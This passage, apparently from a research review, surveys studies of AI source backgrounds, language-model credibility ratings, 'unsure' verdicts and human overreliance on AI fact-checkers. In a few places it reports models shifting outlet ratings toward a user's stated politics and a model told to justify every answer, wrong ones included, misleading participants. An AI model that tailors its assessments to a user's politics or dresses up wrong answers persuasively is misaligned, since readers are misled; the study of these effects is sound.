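GPT-5 mini's texts were more careful about what the evidence meant, and eight of the 27 discussed whether it supported a conclusion about the outlet. For example, one included a warning that a list of Democratic candidates and their endorsers didn't prove that Source New Mexico, a news website, had endorsed anyone. The warning was sensible but made the text longer. GPT-5 mini's backgrounds had a median length of 458 words, compared with 194 for GPT-4o mini, so a reader comparing two sources would have about 900 words to read. Nichols and colleagues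 rated GPT-5 mini's texts lowest of the four models' for relevance, informativeness and verifiability, although they had the lowest error rate.

### The misrated Tax Research UK

Ge and colleagues describe a case in which an incorrect source background contributed to a wrong verdict. The model was asked whether the United Kingdom's deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The correct answer in CONFACT is "yes", and data from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact supported it. A page from Tax Research UK, a website critical of the government, suggested "no". The generated background wrongly labelled Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model answered "no".

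This error misled a language model, but Ge and colleagues don't report that it misled any of their human participants. They looked at 50 wrong answers from Llama 3.1 but don't report how many had this cause, so it's unclear how common such errors are.

It is also unclear how much the background contributed to the mistake. If Full Fact was rated highly too, the model would have had to choose between the two sources on other grounds. The two pages may also have used different years or measures of the deficit, and a more accurate description of Tax Research UK would not have resolved that difference.

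### How models' ratings compare with experts'

A reader can ask a language model how credible an outlet is instead of asking for a full background. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested this with 7,523 news websites. The current version of the study covers nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models saw only each site's web address, with no search results, and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1 or say they didn't know it.

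The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with a combined set of expert ratings. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two raters put the sites in the same order.) Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they were trained on much of the same text. If so, asking three chatbots about an outlet may provide little more evidence than asking one.

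The models also had less information about unpopular sites, which curated ratings are most likely to miss. Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate a site, while smaller ones made more obvious mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which is aldf.org. A background based on such a mistake could describe the wrong organisation's funding and politics in convincing detail.

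In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. The models did worst on outlets that MBFC rates as medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, Llama 66%, and Gemini about half.

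When a reliable site contradicts an unreliable one, these figures suggest that GPT-4o mini would rate both correctly in roughly 57% to 65% of cases and reverse the two ratings in only 1% to 5%, assuming its mistakes on the two sites are independent. In most of the remaining cases, it would rate both sites unreliable, which wouldn't help the reader choose between them.

Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on a homepage had influenced their rating. For sites they rated reliable, GPT-4o mini and Llama often listed "local news". Many local newspapers are reliable, but anyone can put those words on a website. A model that treats them as evidence could rate a fake local newspaper highly, much as students trusted professional-looking pages in the lateral reading study.

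Later work found closer agreement with experts, but for much better-known outlets. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models to rate 47 American and German outlets. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with MBFC's. But two of the models sometimes mentioned MBFC in their explanations, so they may have been repeating ratings from their training data. Repeated ratings would still help a reader who wanted MBFC's opinion, but they wouldn't show that the models can assess an outlet MBFC hasn't rated.

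Turning a written background into a credibility rating adds errors. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate outlets as high, medium or low credibility from written descriptions, its ratings matched the human labels 70% of the time. This may help explain why CONFACT's systems did better when they kept the full background beside each passage than when they filtered or ranked pages by credibility.

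### Political bias in the ratings

Yang and Menczer found that seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning American sites. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, so the result doesn't simply reflect higher expert ratings for those sites. Loru and colleagues similarly found that models mislabelled reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets were right-leaning.

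Wenzel Neves and colleagues offer a different explanation for some of the apparent bias. In their American sample, the models' credibility ratings correlated weakly with Democrats' ratings (0.36 to 0.44) and not at all or negatively with Republicans' ratings. MBFC's ratings showed the same division more strongly, correlating at 0.72 with Democrats' ratings and −0.47 with Republicans'. A model that copied MBFC perfectly would therefore look left-leaning compared with public opinion. This can't explain the other two results, which compare the models with the experts.

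Instructions to the model can increase or reduce its bias. When Yang and Menczer told the models to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, the ratings usually shifted in favour of outlets on that side. Telling them to answer as an independent reduced the bias and brought the ratings closer to the experts'. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics could therefore give readers with different politics different accounts of the same outlet, each favouring the reader's own side.

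### What an "AI-generated" label changes

Readers might rely less on a background if they know that a language model wrote it. Nobody appears to have tested this with source backgrounds, but there is good evidence for news articles. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For a randomly chosen half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

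The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on support for it. Some earlier experiments found a similar drop in perceived accuracy, while others found no clear effect. Wang and colleagues used a large, nationally representative sample, so their estimate is probably more dependable for the British public.

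The label had less effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Based on the published figures, the drop was roughly 0.08 points for them and 0.24 points for everyone else. Wang and colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about the technology. Such labels may have less effect as people become more familiar with it.

Even a larger effect wouldn't necessarily improve verdicts. Readers should distrust a background that gives the wrong owner or overlooks a failed fact-check, but a correct background would carry the same label. If the label lowered trust in both equally, it would give readers some protection from the bad backgrounds but also make the good ones less useful. To tell the two apart, readers would need to check individual statements, for example by following links to the pages they came from.

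## Deciding between a verdict and "unsure"

A checker can compare two contradictory pages, read background information on each outlet, and still not know which page is right. Whether "unsure" is then the best answer depends on how confident the checker is and how much harm a wrong verdict would do. In two studies from 2026, people declined to decide on 11% of claims in one and 54% in the other. The rates differ so much partly because "unsure" can mean several things.

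### What "unsure" can mean

Checkers may answer "unsure" because the evidence is balanced, for example when two equally careful newspapers have interviewed different witnesses. The evidence may also be insufficient, as when every page mentions the claim but none contains anything that would settle it. Sometimes the evidence exists but the checker lacks the skill or time to use it, so somebody else could reach a verdict. Some checkers lean one way but answer "unsure" to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong.

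Researchers who build fact-checking datasets often use the label "not enough information". Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that this label describes a claim together with the evidence supplied, not the claim alone. Even a plainly false claim can therefore correctly receive the label if the pages supplied are poor. They also distinguish a search that finds nothing from a page that covers the right subject but doesn't settle the claim. The second case is harder to recognise, because readers can easily mistake a related page for support.

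Careful readers can still agree fairly well on whether a text settles a claim. Qiu and colleagues used a set procedure to pair scientific claims with related texts that were meant to be insufficient to settle them, then had two annotators check the pairs. The annotators chose the same label 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. In one set of 250 pairs, they judged that about 11% did not belong, for example because the text did support or refute the claim.

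A single "unsure" button doesn't record these differences. FactReview, a program that checks the claims in research papers, uses two labels instead (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). It labels a claim "Unverified" when there is too little evidence, and "Questioned" when the evidence is equally strong on both sides or there is a doubt that the checked paper's authors might be able to resolve.

### How confident a checker should be

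Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "unsure" scores 0. If a checker's verdict has a probability *p* of being right, giving it scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The checker should therefore give a verdict when more than 50% confident if *c* is 1, 75% if *c* is 3, and 90% if *c* is 9.

The likelier side of a true-or-false claim always has a probability of at least 50%, so "unsure" is the better choice only if the penalty for a mistake is larger than the reward for a correct verdict. If a test counts "unsure" as a mistake, *c* is effectively 0 and participants should always guess.

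In the earlier example with two outlets, a checker with accurate backgrounds was 86% confident in outlet A, which is enough for a verdict if *c* is 3 but not if it is 9. A background that greatly overrated outlet B made the checker 68% confident in B, which was usually the wrong side. With *c* at 3, the checker would answer "unsure" and avoid the mistake. A high threshold therefore gives some protection against bad backgrounds, but not against more extreme errors. If the background implied that B was right 99% of the time, the checker would be 92% confident in B and would give a verdict for B with *c* at 3.

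One kind of mistake may be worse than the other. A newspaper might consider it three times as bad to call a true claim false as to call a false claim true. If *c* is 3 for a wrong "false" and 1 for a wrong "true", the newspaper should say "false" only when it is more than 75% sure the claim is false, but "true" when it is more than 50% sure the claim is true. "Unsure" is then the best answer when the claim has a 25% to 50% chance of being true.

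Answering "unsure" can also do harm, for example if a dangerous health rumour spreads in the meantime. If "unsure" loses half a point and *c* is 3, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. Fear of blame raises the threshold. A fact-checker whose editor punishes mistakes but ignores "unsure" may behave as if *c* were 9, even if *c* is only 3 for readers. Readers then miss out on verdicts that were 75% to 90% likely to be right.

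The rule works only if checkers know how reliable their own judgement is. When *c* is 3, someone who feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per verdict.

### Scoring "unsure" answers

The following invented results show why a test needs to report coverage as well as accuracy when answering. Three people each judge 40 claims:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
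| Right | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Wrong | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Unsure | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Score if "unsure" counts as a mistake | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Coverage | 65% | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy when answering | 77% | 50% | 72% |
| Points if *c* = 1 | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Points if *c* = 3 | 2 | −40 | −4 |

Ana and Ben both score 50% if "unsure" counts as a mistake, but Ana's verdicts are usually right and Ben's are no better than coin tosses. Ana could have raised her expected score to 67.5% by tossing a coin for the 14 claims she was unsure about, but that would have made her verdicts less useful to anyone relying on them. The participants in the CONFACT test could have been like either Ana or Ben, because their "unsure" answers weren't reported.

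Coverage and accuracy when answering still don't show whether Ana or Carla did better. Carla gave ten more verdicts than Ana, six right and four wrong. She did better if the penalty for a mistake is less than 1.5 points and worse if it is more.

### How often people decline to decide

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people with university degrees a browser extension for checking statistics in an article about the film industry, along with the underlying data on 1,724 films. Participants chose which claims to check, using tables, charts and two AI tools, and marked each one as verified, misleading or unverifiable. Of their 133 verdicts, 95 were "verified", 23 were "misleading" and 15 (11.3%) were "unverifiable".

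The researchers used "unverifiable" for claims that the data couldn't settle. Participants' average confidence in "unverifiable" verdicts was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for "verified" and 6.3 for "misleading". A person can be certain that data can't settle a claim, so the lower confidence may mean that some participants chose "unverifiable" when they meant "I don't know".

The researchers set answers for only six of the article's claims, one of which was unverifiable. In the accuracy comparison, three of the five verdicts on that claim were correct, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Participants' main problem was accepting weak arguments, not answering "unverifiable" too often. They got 14 of 29 verdicts on the two misleading claims wrong, mostly by marking the claims as verified. Many accepted dramas' top average rating as evidence that audiences universally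 prefer serious storytelling.

Participants could also abstain by moving on without giving a verdict. They investigated 156 claims and left at least 23 without one. Counting these would raise the abstention rate from 11% to about 24%, although some participants may have run out of time rather than chosen to abstain.

The much higher figure comes from ten master's and PhD students with experience reviewing papers. Yue and colleagues gave them 36 research papers and had three students assess each one. The students listed the checkable claims and labelled each claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified, the four labels FactReview uses. They labelled 53.6% of their claims Unverified.

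Lack of time probably explains part of this. The 36 papers came from a group of 60 that contained about 122 claims each. In a later part of the study, students who reviewed papers without help took about 96 minutes per paper, or less than a minute per claim. But some claims are hard to check even with plenty of time. FactReview tried to run the code for 28 papers and got usable evidence from only 8.

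The project's annotators labelled 26% of the claims in the 60 papers "Unverified". The students chose their own claims from a smaller group of papers, so the gap between 26% and their 54% doesn't measure how overcautious the students were.

The results from the two studies can't be combined into an average rate of "unsure" answers:

| | FYI | FactReview |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 people with university degrees | 10 master's and PhD students |
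| Material | One article with its dataset | 36 research papers |
| Who chose the claims | Participants | Participants |
| Label counted as abstaining | "Unverifiable" | "Unverified" |
| Label for balanced evidence | None | "Questioned" |
| Rate | 11.3% of verdicts | 53.6% of claims |

An average across the two studies would depend mainly on how many claims came from each, and it would be a poor guide to how people compare contradictory web pages, which neither study tested. FYI's participants had the data they needed for most claims, while the students often had only the authors' own account of their results. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues also told participants that the study was not testing their speed or correctness, so there was no obvious penalty for making a mistake or answering "unverifiable".

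Yue and colleagues' tests of their software show the trade-off behind the decision rule. They varied how many of the applicable checks a claim had to pass before FactReview would label it Supported. When one check was enough, the software endorsed 84.7% of the claims that were really supported and 10.4% of those with problems. When it needed two thirds of the checks, these figures fell to 77.6% and 6.8%. (Yue and colleagues call the first figure in each pair "coverage", but it isn't the share of claims that received a verdict.)

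Given the number of claims of each kind, the stricter rule loses about 286 correct endorsements and avoids about 110 wrong ones. It is therefore better if a wrong endorsement does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

### How disagreement affects confidence

People generally prefer vague sources that agree over precise ones that conflict, even when the range is the same. For example, they would rather have two sources both say that a medicine helps between 30% and 70% of patients than have one say 30% and the other 70%. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) gives two explanations. Disagreement makes people suspect that the sources aren't credible, and it forces them to contradict at least one source to reach a conclusion. The second resembles fear of blame, because someone who answers "unsure" doesn't have to contradict anybody.

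Conflict aversion isn't universal. When the possible outcome was bad, Smithson's participants were almost evenly split between conflicting sources and vague ones. They even preferred conflicting sources when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely, perhaps because one of the sources then offered some hope. But they considered conflicting sources less credible regardless of how Smithson framed the choice.

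In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of confidence with the medicine example. Their 195 British and American participants rated the sources' credibility at 51 out of 100 when the sources were vague and 38 when they conflicted. Participants' certainty about how well the medicine worked fell from 44 to 32. However, 36% rated the conflicting sources at least as credible as the vague ones.

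Some loss of trust is reasonable when sources disagree. In the example with outlets A and B, the average chance that an outlet is right falls from 75% before they disagree to 50% afterwards, because only one of them can be right. But nearly all the loss should fall on the weaker outlet, B, which drops from 60% to 14%, while A drops only from 90% to 86%. Zhu and colleagues asked for one rating of both sources together, so their results don't show whether participants distrusted one source or both.

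In another of their experiments, 120 people learned that both sources were doctors only after seeing them disagree. The average credibility rating had fallen from 54 to 39 after the disagreement, then rose to 55 with this information. Participants also became more willing to choose the medicine. But one doctor still said 30% and the other 70%, and participants had learned nothing that favoured either figure. Background information that makes both outlets look respectable could similarly reassure a fact-checker without helping to settle the claim.

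It is less clear how strongly people react to conflicting sources when they have no vague sources to compare them with, as fact-checkers usually don't. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), people strongly avoided conflicting information when the alternative was an equally uncertain option with vague information, but they treated conflicting and vague information alike when the alternative was a smaller, certain reward.

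In Zhu and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, participants who saw conflicting information were less willing to choose the uncertain option than those who saw vague information. Each of the 100 participants saw only one kind. The researchers also asked them how credible the sources were, which may have made them more suspicious.

People don't seem to simply ignore disputed information. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, found that pessimistic forecasts partly explained people's aversion to ambiguity and conflict. But these experiments were mostly about choices such as whether to take a medicine or a gamble. They suggest that conflict lowers confidence, but they don't show how often it changes a verdict of "true" or "false" to "unsure".

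### When two voices hide a consensus

People can also see more disagreement than there is. *False balance* means presenting two sides as if they had similar support when nearly all the evidence or expert opinion favours one of them. Journalists can create it by quoting one expert from each side. A checker can do the same by opening only one page that supports a claim and one that denies it.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this in three experiments with film reviews. For each of ten films, American participants saw how many critics had given positive, mixed and negative reviews, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most positive review and the most negative one, and knew how Koehler had chosen them.

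The excerpts made participants distinguish less clearly between films that most critics liked and films that divided the critics. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, with the largest in the experiment that made sure participants read each excerpt by requiring them to rate it. In that experiment, participants who read the two extreme excerpts gave the good films an average of 84.0 out of 100, while those who saw only the counts gave them 88.9.

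Koehler then ran a similar test with 402 people, using real economists' opinions. The economists largely agreed on two of the four issues, with about 90% on one side, and were divided on the other two. Participants who read a comment from each side saw less agreement among the economists in general. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the two high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

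All of Koehler's participants saw the full distribution of opinion, so the experiments show that this information doesn't completely prevent false balance, but not whether it helps. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change. The source of the contrarian view made no difference to how readers responded.

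Fact-checking experiments can also create false balance. If researchers show participants one page on each side, "unsure" may be a reasonable answer given what they saw, even if nearly all the other evidence favours one side. Counting the pages on each side isn't a reliable solution, because outlets copy one another.

### Caution and general doubt

General doubt is a change in *response bias*, which is a person's tendency to believe or reject claims regardless of whether they are true. The following invented example compares such a change with a change in discernment:

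| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Discernment | Accuracy if 80% of claims are false | Accuracy if 80% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 62% | 68% |
| More doubtful of everything | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 68% | 62% |
| Better at telling them apart | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 78% | 72% |

General doubt raises accuracy by 6 points when most claims are false, as in CONFACT, and lowers it by 6 points when most are true, without changing discernment.

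*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports real examples of such doubt. The researchers randomly assigned 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to a control group or one of six groups that saw different social media posts. The posts contained fact-checks, advice on spotting fake or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. All participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

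In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered the average rating of false claims by 0.35 and that of true claims by 0.11. News coverage that warned about misinformation without putting it in context lowered these ratings by 0.14 and 0.13, so it mainly made people more doubtful of true and false claims alike. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved Americans' discernment. Nothing improved discernment in Poland, and the news coverage without context made it worse there.

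The paper's abstract overstates how consistent these effects were. It says all the interventions reduced belief in false information, but in Poland only the fact-checks did so, and no effect was statistically significant in Hong Kong. In the United States, the effects had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again a week later.

Hoes and colleagues argue that extra doubt can do more harm than good because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. This objection is stronger for everyday reading than for fact-checking, where more of the claims are false. But even a fact-checker gains little from background information that casts doubt on both outlets, because the claim is still either true or false.

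Hoes and colleagues didn't test source backgrounds, and Prike and colleagues' results with credibility badges show that people can be given information about sources without becoming more doubtful in general.

"Unsure" answers are justified if people give them mainly when their verdicts would have been unreliable. Researchers can check this by asking for a best guess after each "unsure". If Ana guessed correctly on 7 of her 14 unsure claims, she was right to hold back if *c* was above 1. If she guessed correctly on 12, she was too cautious for a *c* of 3, because those guesses would have earned her 12 points and the 2 wrong ones would have lost her 6.

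### When "unsure" is the right answer

"Unsure" is the right answer if, after a reasonable search, the more likely verdict still falls below the threshold. The right answer can change as evidence appears. A checker who had only the first reports about Pogba should have answered "unsure", then changed to "false" once Pogba denied the story.

Disagreement between two pages is not enough to justify "unsure". If one outlet is much more reliable, or one page links to an original document that settles the matter, the checker may have good reason for a verdict. If a decisive document is probably easy to find, the checker should look for it before answering "unsure". This is why some tests offer "do more research" as a separate answer.

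Some claims, such as the NewsBench claim about what "most states" say, are worded too vaguely to judge. A checker can report how many governments made the statement and explain that the verdict depends on what "most" means. Answering "unsure" would wrongly suggest that the facts were missing.

An "unsure" is more useful if it comes with a reason. FactReview lists the missing materials for an Unverified claim and sets out both sides for a claim with balanced evidence. A human checker could also write that neither article names a witness, or that the official figures come out next month. Readers would then know what evidence to look for and that the checker had not run out of time.

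## Relying on an automated fact-checker's verdict

A checker who can't decide between two pages can ask an AI tool for a verdict, and many people ask one before opening any pages. In recent experiments, people accepted between about a fifth and four fifths of a tool's wrong verdicts, depending partly on what accompanied the verdicts. They usually caught more errors when they could see the underlying evidence, and fewer when they saw only a fluent explanation.

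### Trust, reliance and overreliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a tool, and *reliance* is what the person does with its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people accept the tool's verdicts. Someone may distrust a chatbot but still accept its answer because checking would take too long. People can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting correct advice.

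An average accuracy score combines two kinds of mistakes: accepting the tool's wrong verdicts and rejecting its correct ones. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 claims. One group of users accepts every verdict and gets 80 right. Another group catches 15 of the tool's 20 errors but rejects 15 of its correct verdicts, so it also gets 80 right. The average doesn't show that the first group caught none of the errors. Everyone in that group also makes the same 20 mistakes, so asking several of them is no more useful than asking one, just as six outlets that copied the same report provide no more evidence than one.

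### Experiments with chatbots from 2023

An early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found both a gain in average accuracy and this kind of hidden harm. In it, 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Online workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. The participants were split into five groups, which saw different kinds of help. The AI verdicts and explanations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

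| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

(The two approximate figures are weighted averages of the columns to their right.)

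People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read passages, and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they accepted its verdict about 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help.

Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. Explanations therefore led to higher average accuracy than passages only if ChatGPT was right about more than 19/(19 + 8), or 70%, of the claims. A more accurate tool would raise the average further, but if people behaved the same way, they would still miss most of its errors.

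Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people then did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. These arguments were not significantly better than passages, whether ChatGPT's verdict was right or wrong. One reason is that ChatGPT sometimes generated false support for the wrong side. For example, one argument said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, although he ranked fifth, and some participants believed it. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

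*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, in which 2,159 Americans saw 20 true and 20 false political headlines. Some participants saw ChatGPT's fact-check under each headline, some saw a fact-check written by people, and a control group saw neither. Within each group, some said whether they believed the headlines, and the rest said whether they would share them.

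ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) as false and the other two as uncertain. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only 3 as true, 4 as false and 13 as uncertain. It therefore gave a definite verdict on 25 of the 40 headlines (about 63%), and 21 of those verdicts (84%) were correct.

These fact-checks did not improve discernment. For belief, the estimated effect was a loss of 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 10.0 to a gain of 0.9). Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because its answers often included phrases such as "It is possible that", which readers could take as mild support. The rise comes from only two headlines, so it might not apply to other "unsure" answers.

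Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. The version of ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested often had no information about the events in the headlines, which a current chatbot can search for. People's responses to wrong or uncertain answers may have changed less, and newer experiments have studied these responses with better tools.

### Showing the evidence with the verdict

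In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. With each claim, participants saw an AI verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to either use the verdict or choose "do more research".

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so 67% of the verdicts they used were correct, compared with 50% of those they saw. If they had behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, about 95% of the verdicts they used would have been correct. But they would also have sent 30% of verdicts for more research, even though about four in five of those were correct. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

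Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Some groups saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Explanations made people less likely to open every document but didn't noticeably change how often they used correct or wrong verdicts. The explanations pointed to particular passages in the documents, which may have made errors easier to spot than in Si and colleagues' experiment.

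The researchers hid where the documents came from and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Many participants still tried to judge the sources by the documents' format, language and, most often, use of statistics. Some found a document more credible because it contained numbers, which an unreliable publisher can easily invent. Background on the sources would at least give such readers a better basis for their guesses, but the experiment didn't test this.

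The two documents also didn't have to disagree. Both, for example, refuted a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The experiment therefore shows how people check an AI verdict against evidence rather than how they choose between conflicting sources.

Overall, participants who trusted the AI more also used its verdicts more often (*r* = 0.43), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three explanation groups. These results are hard to reconcile because trust did not differ noticeably between the groups, so the link between trust and reliance in this experiment is uncertain.

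### Links that few people open

Most chatbots provide links instead of showing the documents. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how links and explanations affect how much people rely on an AI's answers. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of them were wrong.

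| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who agreed when it was correct | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to three sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links on their own made people more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

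Links had this effect even though participants opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to open links, and those who did may have been more careful in general, which could explain part of the gap.

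The linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources, so links to bad pages could have reassured them too. The source ratings and background information described earlier might help, but only if readers see them without opening the link.

People were also better at catching errors when Theta contradicted itself. For example, one explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and these may have been easier for other reasons. Contradictions were also the most common reason people rejected wrong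 explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. More capable models probably contradict themselves less, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check an AI's work. Their 162 participants each reviewed 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

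| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy overall | Correct answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given AI explanations caught only about half as many errors as people given paragraphs. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The groups differed most on answers that combined information from several parts of an article. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of support.

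Irons and colleagues asked the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would "check the answer and explain why it thinks the answer is correct or not". This made the explanations unusually misleading, because people thought they were reading an independent check. A model that looked for errors might have helped more.

Even so, the trade-off resembles the one in the other experiments. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate on average with explanations than with paragraphs only if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The equivalent figure is 70% for explanations and passages in Si and colleagues' experiment, and 75% for explanations and links in Kim and colleagues'. These estimates assume that people would respond in the same way to a more accurate tool, and that both kinds of mistake are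 equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the 74% figure rises to about 90%.

### Confidence labels and what happens after an error

Developers could instead tell people how confident the tool is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this with 5,151 American users of AI. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots had a label, such as "high confidence", a percentage or icons of sources, and others had none.

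People could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure medicine that was five times too high. Answers with high-confidence labels were rated 3.77 and those with low-confidence labels 3.62, so the labels affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did.

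The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were correct, so the experiment shows how strongly labels influence people, but not whether accurate labels would help them.

After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between types of label disappeared, and correctness mattered far more. Among people who had seen a confidence label, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell most after a wrong answer labelled "high confidence". In practice, users often never find out that an answer was wrong, so they can keep trusting a tool after it makes mistakes.

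People may also interpret "85% confident" in different ways. In interviews with eight AI users, some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, which would leave little reason to check it again.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for the same paper, about 95% said they verified some of the answers they received, most often by searching online. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed about 369,000 cases from real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. They may have checked more often than this, because the records don't show whether they also searched elsewhere.

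Chatbots often gave users little to check. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some users may have seen links that the saved conversations did not preserve. Readers can't look up a source when an answer refers to "official reports" without naming one.

### Trust in AI and in human fact-checkers

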